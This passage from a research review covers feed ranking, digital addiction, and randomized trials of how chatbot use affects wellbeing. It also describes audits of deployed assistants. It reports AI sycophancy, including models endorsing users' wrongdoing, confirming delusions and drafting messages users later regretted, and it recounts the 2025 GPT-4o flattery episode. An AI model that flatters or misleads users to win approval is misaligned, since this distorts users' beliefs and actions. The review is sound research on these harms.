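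Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by her answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward her opponents stayed about the same. A feed that follows stated wishes could therefore leave people hearing mostly from those who agree with them. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side, they greatly reduced that hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

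The platform can choose from far more than twenty tweets, and its algorithm had picked about half of those twenty for engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Nobody used the re-sorted feed, which existed only in the analysis. The audit compares two measures of what people wanted on a single day, so it cannot show whether months with either feed would change their preferences.

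For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) a values questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory in autumn 2024. A language model then labelled the values expressed in the posts available to each user. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their own priorities (average rank correlation 0.30), while the values that the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with those priorities (−0.15). In a second sample, the mismatch remained for Democrats (−0.20), but the promoted values slightly matched Republicans' priorities (0.04).

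Likes and reposts matched people's stated values well. Replies matched them much less, and for Democrats went slightly against them. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who argues with a post may be shown more posts that annoy her. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual behavior cover 961 actions by 149 people. If it is right, a platform could bring its ranking closer to users' values by giving replies less weight, without first asking users what they value.

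At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, experts from seven platforms agreed that many of these platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and include the prediction in the ranking. They also agreed that this can improve retention. Engagement still has much more influence than these predictions on what people see.

### Separating habit from lack of self-control

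A person may use an app more than she would like because past use has made it more appealing or because she can't resist it in the moment. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, separated these causes in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. In their model, a stock of habit s grows with use x and fades over time:

s_{t+1} = ρ (s_t + x_t),

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The larger the stock, the more appealing the next session. Temptation enters as an extra term, γx, which affects the choice in the moment but does not count when the person plans ahead. It has the same role as the pull T that kept the late-night user talking with her chatbot.

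The experiment used separate treatments to test for habit formation and self-control problems. Some participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. If use were not habit-forming, it should have returned to normal once the payments stopped. Independently of the payments, some participants got a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps, with the limits taking effect the next day. People who expect no trouble with self-control have little reason to want such limits.

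The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day while they lasted. People still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The optional limits cut use by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks, though about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. More than three weeks after the last survey, 78 percent of those with the tool still had limits tight enough to restrict them. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

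From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for an average of 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 percent. This is more than twice the direct effect of the limits, because giving in today also strengthens the habit. *Digital addiction*, a later policy paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that the figure is under 10 minutes for 22 percent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 percent.

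Like Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the calculation assumes that the plan a person makes in advance is their real preference. The assumption is reasonable here, since people who set limits kept them for weeks.

The payments come closest to changing what people wanted. After three weeks of lighter use, people used the apps less even though nobody was paying them to. Some may have deleted an app or turned off its notifications, which would reduce use without reducing desire. The effect was fading, and if it kept shrinking at the same rate, only about 3 minutes a day would remain nine weeks later. The limits, by contrast, helped people act on a wish they already had. Because participants kept the tool throughout, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have used the apps less without it.

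Both the payments and the limits brought people's use closer to what they called ideal. The payments raised an index of subjective wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no clear change in happiness or life satisfaction. The limits raised the index by 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

Participants also predicted quite accurately that using the apps less would make it easier to keep using them less. But those who learned three weeks ahead that they would receive payments barely cut down beforehand, even though doing so would have made the paid weeks easier. Similarly, the late-night user might know that each late night makes the next more tempting and still stay up.

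The experiment predates the rise of short videos. Its surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideals, so a tool hidden in a settings menu would probably have less effect. Allcott and colleagues also want research to distinguish engaging features from addictive ones by asking whether users would choose a feature in advance. Both can increase the time people spend, but only engaging features make people better off by their own long-run standards.

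### Feeds with goals that users set

Platforms have started to let people steer their feeds directly. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes topic sliders on TikTok and a YouTube trial in which users type what they want more or less of. Several recent studies go further and let users choose the values or purposes behind the ranking.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had a language model score posts on X from 0 to 6 for each of 19 values in Schwartz's theory. The user gives each value a weight w between −1 and 1, and the post's rank depends on

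score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉.

Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1, achievement −0.5 and everything else 0. A post about helping a neighbour, rated 5 for caring and 0 for achievement, scores 5. A manager's boast about how well she looks after her team, rated 3 for caring and 6 for achievement, scores 0 and ranks lower in the feed.

In the first experiment, 141 people compared X's own ranking with a ranking by a value they held strongly, and correctly identified the value-based one in 76 percent of trials, against 50 percent expected from guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. The resulting feeds had almost nothing in common with X's order, and people found them harder to recognize when they had adjusted several values at once. These experiments tested accuracy and show that users can see the values they asked for, but they did not test whether anyone was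 better off with the new feed or wanted different things after using it. Epstein, who also worked on this system, warns in Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that ranking by stated values might do little more than echo personal tastes.

Feeds based on people's stated wishes don't have to be echo chambers. *Bonsai* (2025) reports a field study in which 15 people spent several weeks with feeds they had described in their own words. Participants used the feeds to filter out toxic posts and to find new material. They felt more in control, though some found it an effort to say what they wanted.

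People don't always want to use a service less. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes an app that lets people switch between a search-based version of YouTube, called Focus, and a recommendation-based one, called Explore. Participants spent more time in Focus (a median of 145 minutes, against 117 in Explore) and still rated it higher for satisfaction, control and fit with their goals. In a survey, only 37 percent of people's goals for YouTube were about spending less time. Viewing time is a fair measure for the late-night user, who wants to stop earlier, but for someone who wants better videos, a fall in viewing time might mean that the change had failed.

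The largest of these tests took place on Instagram, where users can tell the system which of their inferred interests they don't want. *CLEAR* (2026) randomly gave some users a version that also demoted topics similar to the rejected one, while others kept the existing filter. With the new version, the unwanted interest reappeared 12 percent less often on the same day and 24 percent less often after 28 days. These figures measure how well the system followed requests, not whether users' preferences changed, so a user who asked for less dieting content may have wanted it as much as ever.

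None of these studies tests whether setting goals changes those goals. Researchers could ask people what they want from their feeds, let a random half set up a feed accordingly, and ask everyone again a few months later.

### When the feed changes its users

A ranking can change people's opinions even when nobody intends it to. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged more and became more conservative in their political opinions. According to Science Media Centre's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the shift included views on the war in Ukraine and on the criminal investigations into Donald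 Trump. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

This asymmetry may explain why earlier experiments that turned off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects, since participants had already used those algorithms for years. It also makes asking people what they want a less reliable remedy, because a survey of long-time users records opinions that the feed has already influenced, and a ranking fitted to those answers would preserve the influence. The experiment provides no evidence that the new opinions were better or worse for the people who held them.

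To find out whether a feed is good for people, researchers need to measure stated wishes, behaviour and wellbeing together. Solheim and Wang (2026), in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, registered an experiment that would measure all three, but it has no results so far. Their earlier field experiment found that algorithms suggest more weight-loss videos to users who show an interest in body positivity. In the new experiment, they plan to ask at least 1,000 women aged 18 to 26 how much they would pay to avoid certain kinds of video, and then show them randomly assigned feeds for ten minutes. They will record whether the women skip the videos they said they would pay to avoid, and how their mood and body image differ afterwards. If a woman watched weight-loss videos to the end, an engagement-based system would treat this as a sign that she wanted more, even if she had offered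 money not to see them.

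## Trials that measure wellbeing after people use AI or stop using it

A person can come to want a chatbot more without enjoying it more or being better off. Psychologists distinguish wanting, the pull to have or repeat something, from liking, the enjoyment it gives. The two usually go together, but a gambler with an addiction can crave the next bet while enjoying it less than he used to. A company that tracks only whether users return, or how they rate a conversation, would not notice the difference. Several randomized trials since 2025 have followed chatbot users for days or weeks, and most measured more than one of these outcomes.

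### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had its own experiences and gradually confides in the user, while a relationship-avoiding one is cold and formal.

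Written instructions could produce both kinds, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. The researchers therefore changed the internal calculations of the model, Llama-3.1-70B. The model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. At one middle layer, the researchers added a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector v, in an adjustable amount λ:

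new activations = old activations + λv.

The researchers trained a steering vector, v, on pairs of replies to the same message, so that adding v made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the other reply more likely. The trial multiplied v by one of five values of λ, from −1 to +1. In tests, requests such as "act more like a tool" barely changed how the steered model behaved.

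In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked with one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British policy debates, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. The table shows how the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) differed from the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). The first five rows use 100-point scales, and the last two are in standard deviations.

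| Measure | What it reflects | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | Liking | +7.40 |
| Likeable | Liking | +5.44 |
| Helpful | Approval | +0.22, no clear difference |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | Wanting | +6.04 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | Wanting | +5.83 |
| Emotional health after a month | Wellbeing | 0.00, no clear difference |
| Social health after a month | Wellbeing | +0.04, no clear difference |

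After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by about 3 points, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by slightly more. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and a little faster for the relationship-seeking ones. Participants also felt less and less understood by the chatbot over the month.

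A developer who trained a chatbot on ratings of first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy a friendly version a month later. The late-night user might similarly come to enjoy each conversation less and mind more when she goes without one.

The evidence about wanting is less direct than the evidence about liking. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether, so the question may have meant something different to them. People can also be sad to lose something without feeling driven to use it. Because participants were paid to talk every weekday, their attendance does not show how much they would have talked by choice. After the month ended, 44 percent chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, but the relationship-seeking versions did not get clearly more goodbyes on average. Participants' stated interest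 in future companionship is better evidence, because the researchers had also asked about it beforehand. A single conversation had no such effect on that interest a month later.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their ratings changed. For 23 percent, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. Ordinary variation in ratings would put some people in this group by chance, so the randomized comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who talked with a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, there was one more for every 11.

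The friendlier versions made very little difference to emotional health, with a plausible range from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. They improved mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, though this benefit shrank over the month. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so these comparisons cannot show whether a month with either kind is better than a month with none. The researchers also compared the participants with 1,506 others who had talked with the chatbot only once. Compared with that group, emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations higher after a month of political conversations and about the same after a month of emotional ones. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so other differences between the groups may explain these results.

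The steering vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. Some of the effects on liking and wanting may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing with people more.

### Flattery and the willingness to make up

Other experiments directly varied how much the AI agreed with users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 language models with people who gave advice on the same problems. The models endorsed the user's actions 49 percent more often than the people did. On posts where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

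The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. People who got the flattering replies were less willing to apologize, put things right or change their own behaviour. Their willingness was 28 and 21 percent lower in the imagined disputes and 10 percent lower in the live conversations, where the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. People who got flattering replies in the live conversations also felt about one point more in the right.

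In an earlier version of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants in the live experiment rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9 percent higher for quality than the critical chatbot's. They also said they were 13 percent more likely to use the flattering one again for similar questions, so training on such ratings would reward flattery. Participants described the two chatbots as "objective" and "fair" about equally often.

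In the live experiment, however, the comparison chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Part of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. The flattering chatbot was more realistic because it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

The experiments measured approval and intentions immediately afterwards, not wellbeing. Making up after a quarrel is often good for both people, but someone who apologizes too readily might be better off holding firm. In the live experiment, the researchers had only one person's account of each quarrel and could not tell who was at fault.

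*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical agreement could do harm.

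By the end of the trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent no less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, and statistically this accounted for about 41 percent of the difference in satisfaction. They were also more inclined to turn to the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family. Their emotional wellbeing did not differ from that of people with the other two chatbots.

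In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions and chose which one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 percent of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Approval and social satisfaction therefore moved in opposite directions, although in different groups of people. The loss of satisfaction was small, and the researchers had registered it in advance as an exploratory measure. Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, tempers the findings of Cheng and colleagues. Discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with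 the neutral one. This fits the suspicion that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical chatbot, though blaming someone is different from being unwilling to apologize.

### Advice that people follow without feeling better

A user may follow a chatbot's advice and still be no better off. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,302 British adults for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Most participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, everyone said whether they had followed its advice and again answered questions about their mood and wellbeing.

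Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 percent said they had. Nobody checked whether participants had followed the advice, and the high figure for hobbies suggests that some people say yes easily.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored about 0.09 standard deviations lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was about 0.02 and could have been chance. Rates of noticeably worse depression and anxiety were also similar, at roughly 6 to 8 percent in each group.

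People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, by 0.11, but this difference was larger in the hobby group, at 0.17. Advice about a hobby such as watercolours probably does not improve someone's life more than advice about a failing marriage. A likelier explanation is that people who are ready to change something both act on suggestions and feel better, whatever the suggestions are.

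People in the hobby group may also have benefited from chatting with GPT-4o. The trial therefore shows that advice added no lasting benefit beyond that of conversation, but not whether either was better than no conversation. Each person had only one conversation, and two or three weeks may be too soon for a change of career to improve someone's life. A second model screened the chatbot's messages and replaced those it flagged as harmful, so the trial may understate the risks of ordinary use.

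### What knowing the user adds

If value learning improves people's lives, an assistant with more information about its user should help them more. In half of their advice conditions, Luettgau and colleagues gave the chatbot the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. This raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. Wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher than with the chatbots that lacked this information, but no higher than in the hobby group.

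In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the chatbot's memory of past conversations had no effect on liking or wellbeing, though participants clearly noticed it. It made them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had a summary of earlier conversations, some had a profile drawn from a survey, and some had neither. How close participants felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated conversations than on personalization.

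These results give little support to the idea that users are better off when a chatbot knows more about them. They are also a limited test of that idea, because the chatbots had facts about users and records of what they had said, but nobody trained them to work out what each person valued and act on it over months.

### Trials that found a benefit

Some trials find that people feel better after talking with a chatbot. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), participants either wrote in a journal or talked with a version of GPT-4 instructed to be empathic and help them explore their feelings. People were happier after the conversation than after journaling, and the difference was larger for topics that are unpleasant to write about alone, such as guilt.

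In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues similarly report experiments in which talking with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching videos. People who talked with a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each session. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect.

The largest effects come from a chatbot built for treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults access to Therabot, which they had trained on therapeutic dialogues written with the help of clinicians, and put another 104 on a waiting list. All 210 had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among the participants with depression, depressive symptoms fell by about 0.85 standard deviations more in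 the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group after four weeks, and the benefit was still there a month later.

Several differences, including what the comparison group did, help reconcile these results with the trials that found no benefit. People on a waiting list get no attention and know they are missing something, which tends to make a treatment look better. Luettgau and colleagues might also have found a benefit if they had compared advice with waiting, and the gap that Heinz and colleagues found might have been smaller if their comparison group had used a friendly chatbot with no training in therapy.

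The participants also differed. Someone with serious depression has more room to improve than a typical adult, and has a specific problem that established methods can treat. Therabot's designers built it to treat that problem, and staff watched the conversations for signs of danger. General-purpose assistants are not designed for this, and most of the people in the month-long trials did not need treatment.

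The results also depend on when wellbeing is measured. The journaling and companion experiments asked people how they felt just after a conversation. Kirk and colleagues also found an immediate lift in mood, but it weakened with repetition and did not appear in the monthly measures. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes a similar split in research on AI companions. Companions can ease loneliness in the moment, but heavy and emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse over time, especially for people with little support from others.

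The short-term benefits are still real. On a hedonist view, an hour of relief has value even if it has no lasting effect. But while these trials show that people feel better, they provide little evidence about whether people come to want better things. Therabot may have helped some users want company or exercise again, since depression takes away such desires, but the trial measured symptoms.

### A month of ChatGPT

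In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested whether the way people use a general-purpose chatbot affects their loneliness. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness and time spent with other people. They also measured emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use, which are both closer to wanting than to wellbeing.

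On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less at the end of the month. They all used ChatGPT, so the season or outside events could explain both changes.

The differences between the groups were small. For the same amount of use, people with a voice chatbot scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than text users on a four-point loneliness scale and were also less dependent. Adjusting for the amount of use makes these results harder to interpret, because voice users chose to talk for longer, averaging up to 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text users. The adjustment leaves out any effect voice has through longer use, and it may match unusually keen text users with unusually reluctant voice users.

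In the most widely quoted result, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for how they had started. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to use it more, and someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked with the chatbot more because she was lonely. Use was also modest, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, which is less than the late-night user spends each evening.

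People who discussed personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics. Two of the other trials had similar results. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones, and in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, talking about a problem was briefly worse than talking about hobbies. All three differences are small, but they count against the hope that just talking about one's life with a general-purpose chatbot improves it. Personal topics did not have a consistent effect on attachment. They were associated with less dependence in the ChatGPT trial, but emotional topics increased reliance by 8.6 points out of 100 in the steering trial. The two trials used different questions and comparison topics.

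### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants so they could measure the effects of regular use. The 625 participants were Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. The one-day break gave the comparison group a similar task, so its members would be less likely to drop out or guess what the researchers expected. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

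Most participants (84 percent) used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than for company. Only 3.2 percent of the conversations were about relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of participants had never used AI socially.

The table shows how the 14-day group differed from the one-day group, in standard deviations, after adjusting for where each group started.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks after they ended |
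|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Mood | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Broader wellbeing | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Sense of competence | No clear difference | +0.18 |
| Sense of autonomy | No clear difference | +0.18 |

The effect on loneliness is small, and the second figure isn't evidence that it grew, because the first is an average of several surveys during the two weeks and the second comes from the 442 people who answered a later survey. The difference did remain in that later survey, when people were free to use AI again.

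People in the 14-day group also saw others in person more often (0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (0.10). In daily reports, they interacted with more people than the comparison group did, and the gap widened over the two weeks. The increase in time spent socializing was not statistically clear on average, but it also grew over that period. They worked about as long as before.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that people became less lonely after giving up AI because assistants replace small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. When participants described in their own words how their social lives had changed, about 42 percent reported better social interactions, and about as many reported little or no change. About 8 percent mentioned asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, and another 9 percent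 mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. The effect of giving up AI was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not for those who used it more each day.

The study's design allows other explanations. Participants who stayed off AI for 14 days earned $80, while the comparison group earned $5.71, and the extra money might have paid for a few evenings out. Only 74 percent of the comparison group finished the last survey of the main study, compared with 86 percent of the 14-day group. If the happier members of the comparison group dropped out, the rest would look lonelier. This is less likely because an analysis that gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to leave produced similar results. About a fifth of those who finished the 14-day break had used AI at some point during it, which would tend to make the effect look smaller. Participants also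 knew what they had given up and might have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, but then they would probably have reported better moods too.

People who would not give up AI for $40 a week could not take part. They probably include a disproportionate share of the most attached users, so the results may not apply to those users. Two weeks without a chatbot might lead someone like the late-night user, who relies on one for company, to call her friends, or leave her with nobody to talk to.

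The evidence is mixed on whether participants chose to use AI less after the break. Two weeks after it ended, people in the 14-day group reported spending less time with AI than the comparison group did (0.43 standard deviations) and using it less intensively (0.28). But the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them show no clear difference between the groups in messages, sessions or minutes. Members of the 14-day group did spend about 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT over two weeks than they had before the study, a drop of roughly five minutes a day. However, the difference between the groups was too small for the researchers to attribute that drop to the longer break.

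Participants may have cut down on other assistants, which the ChatGPT records leave out. Use also varies a lot between people, so records from 326 of them could miss a modest reduction. Or participants may have come to think they use AI less without actually using it less. The Facebook experiment gave firmer evidence because it also measured the price people put on the service. Researchers could do the same here by asking participants again after the break how much money they would need to give up AI for another week. If the late-night user first asked for $40 and then for only $10 after the break, that drop would be better evidence of a weaker desire for the chatbot than her own estimate of how often she had opened it.

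## Records and surveys of deployed assistants

The trials in which people used or gave up a chatbot lasted about a month at most, and the researchers usually chose the topics or the amount of use. Company records show what people say to assistants in ordinary life, including in crises that no researcher could ethically arrange. But these records lack random assignment, and most studies of them come from the companies that sell the assistants.

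### Conversations that could distort beliefs, values or actions

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. They define values as principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences.

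A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for distortion. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The second model also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message she had sent.

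| What could be distorted | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential was most common for beliefs, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential was rarer for value judgments and actions, but still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software, which made up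 roughly 40 percent of use.

Users' beliefs were mostly at risk when a user voiced a suspicion, the assistant emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on that confirmation. The assistant rarely invented the false belief. When users wanted a value judgment, they typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and accepted the assistant's answer. When they wanted help with an action, they typically asked what to write to someone, and often seemed to send the assistant's words unchanged.

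The study's main figures count conversations in which AI could undermine people's judgment, so Anthropic's summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), overstates the result when it describes the study as finding how often this happens. The figures are also uncertain because severe cases are rare. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human one, but the scale had only four levels, and a moderate case could be rated severe and still fall within that margin. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, such errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 percent of conversations rated severe.

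The ratings also don't measure whether a person's values got better or worse. If the late-night user asks Claude every evening whether she should go to bed and does whatever it says, she is handing over a decision, so the conversation could count towards the total even if the advice is good and she sleeps better. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, a view they link to Carl Rogers, and that a well-meaning assistant may still disempower a user by replacing her judgment with its own. Their study is therefore mainly about how people arrive at their values. A person who cares more about friendship because Claude told her to could end up as well off as someone who worked it out herself.

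The researchers found no sign that anyone's value judgments had actually been distorted, but this is weak reassurance because they could detect a distortion only if the user recognized it in the same conversation. If a chatbot had gradually persuaded a woman that friends are overrated, for example, she would have no reason to complain.

### Approval, regret and the wish to defer

Users can give Claude's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations with these ratings, separate from the 1.5 million. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all rated conversations. This was true for distortion of beliefs, value judgments and actions alike.

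The share of thumbs-up was well below average when users seemed to have acted on the conversation and there were signs of distorted value judgments or actions. Some of these users had sent partners, relatives or people they were attracted to messages that Claude drafted, and regretted it immediately. The summary of about 50 such cases includes phrases like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and most kept those beliefs.

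In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, ratings of one chatbot dropped after customers learned what they had bought. Sharma and colleagues' findings do not establish that approval falls once people see the results of an assistant's advice, because they compared different conversations and did not ask the same people to rate a conversation twice. Their signs of distorted action also often included regret, and people who express regret will naturally give fewer thumbs-up. The result for beliefs doesn't have this problem, and it is more worrying because a developer who waited for users to have second thoughts in those cases would not see any.

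Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It rose even among conversations on the same subjects, so an increase in questions about relationships doesn't fully explain the change. Users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters, or newer models may have made so many fewer ordinary errors that people with technical complaints stopped leaving ratings. Two new Claude models were released at about the same time, but the increase was gradual. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any one cause.

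Developers who trained a model directly on these ratings would probably reward some of the flagged behaviour. In practice, developers use a reward model, so the researchers tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, such as a verdict on someone's partner, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Another Claude model then wrote 32 replies to each. In best-of-N sampling, researchers draw N replies and keep the one the reward model scores highest, so a larger N gives the reward model more influence.

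Suppose half of the replies to a prompt are disempowering. With N = 4, a reward model that always scores such replies below the others would select one only when all four are disempowering, which happens about 6 percent of the time, or (1/2)⁴. A model that always scores them above the others would select one 94 percent of the time, and a model whose scores are unrelated to disempowerment would do so 50 percent of the time. The real reward model behaved much like the last of these, since the rate of disempowering replies hardly changed as N grew.

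The result is less alarming than the raw ratings, from which one might have expected the rate to rise. But it means training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not reliably discourage these replies, even when better ones were available. The prompts were deliberately extreme, so the test doesn't measure how often this would matter in ordinary use.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the approval might also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Patients defer to doctors about their treatment, and many are right to. The late-night user may be tired of arguing with herself every evening and prefer to be told when to stop. Her thumbs-up at midnight could reflect either an informed preference or a lapse. It would look more like an informed preference if she still wanted the arrangement the following afternoon, knowing how often the assistant had been wrong, and more like a lapse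 if she was dismayed to learn how much she had handed over.

### The GPT-4o episode

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, both from 2025, OpenAI describes what happened after it added users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model, released on 25 April that year, flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

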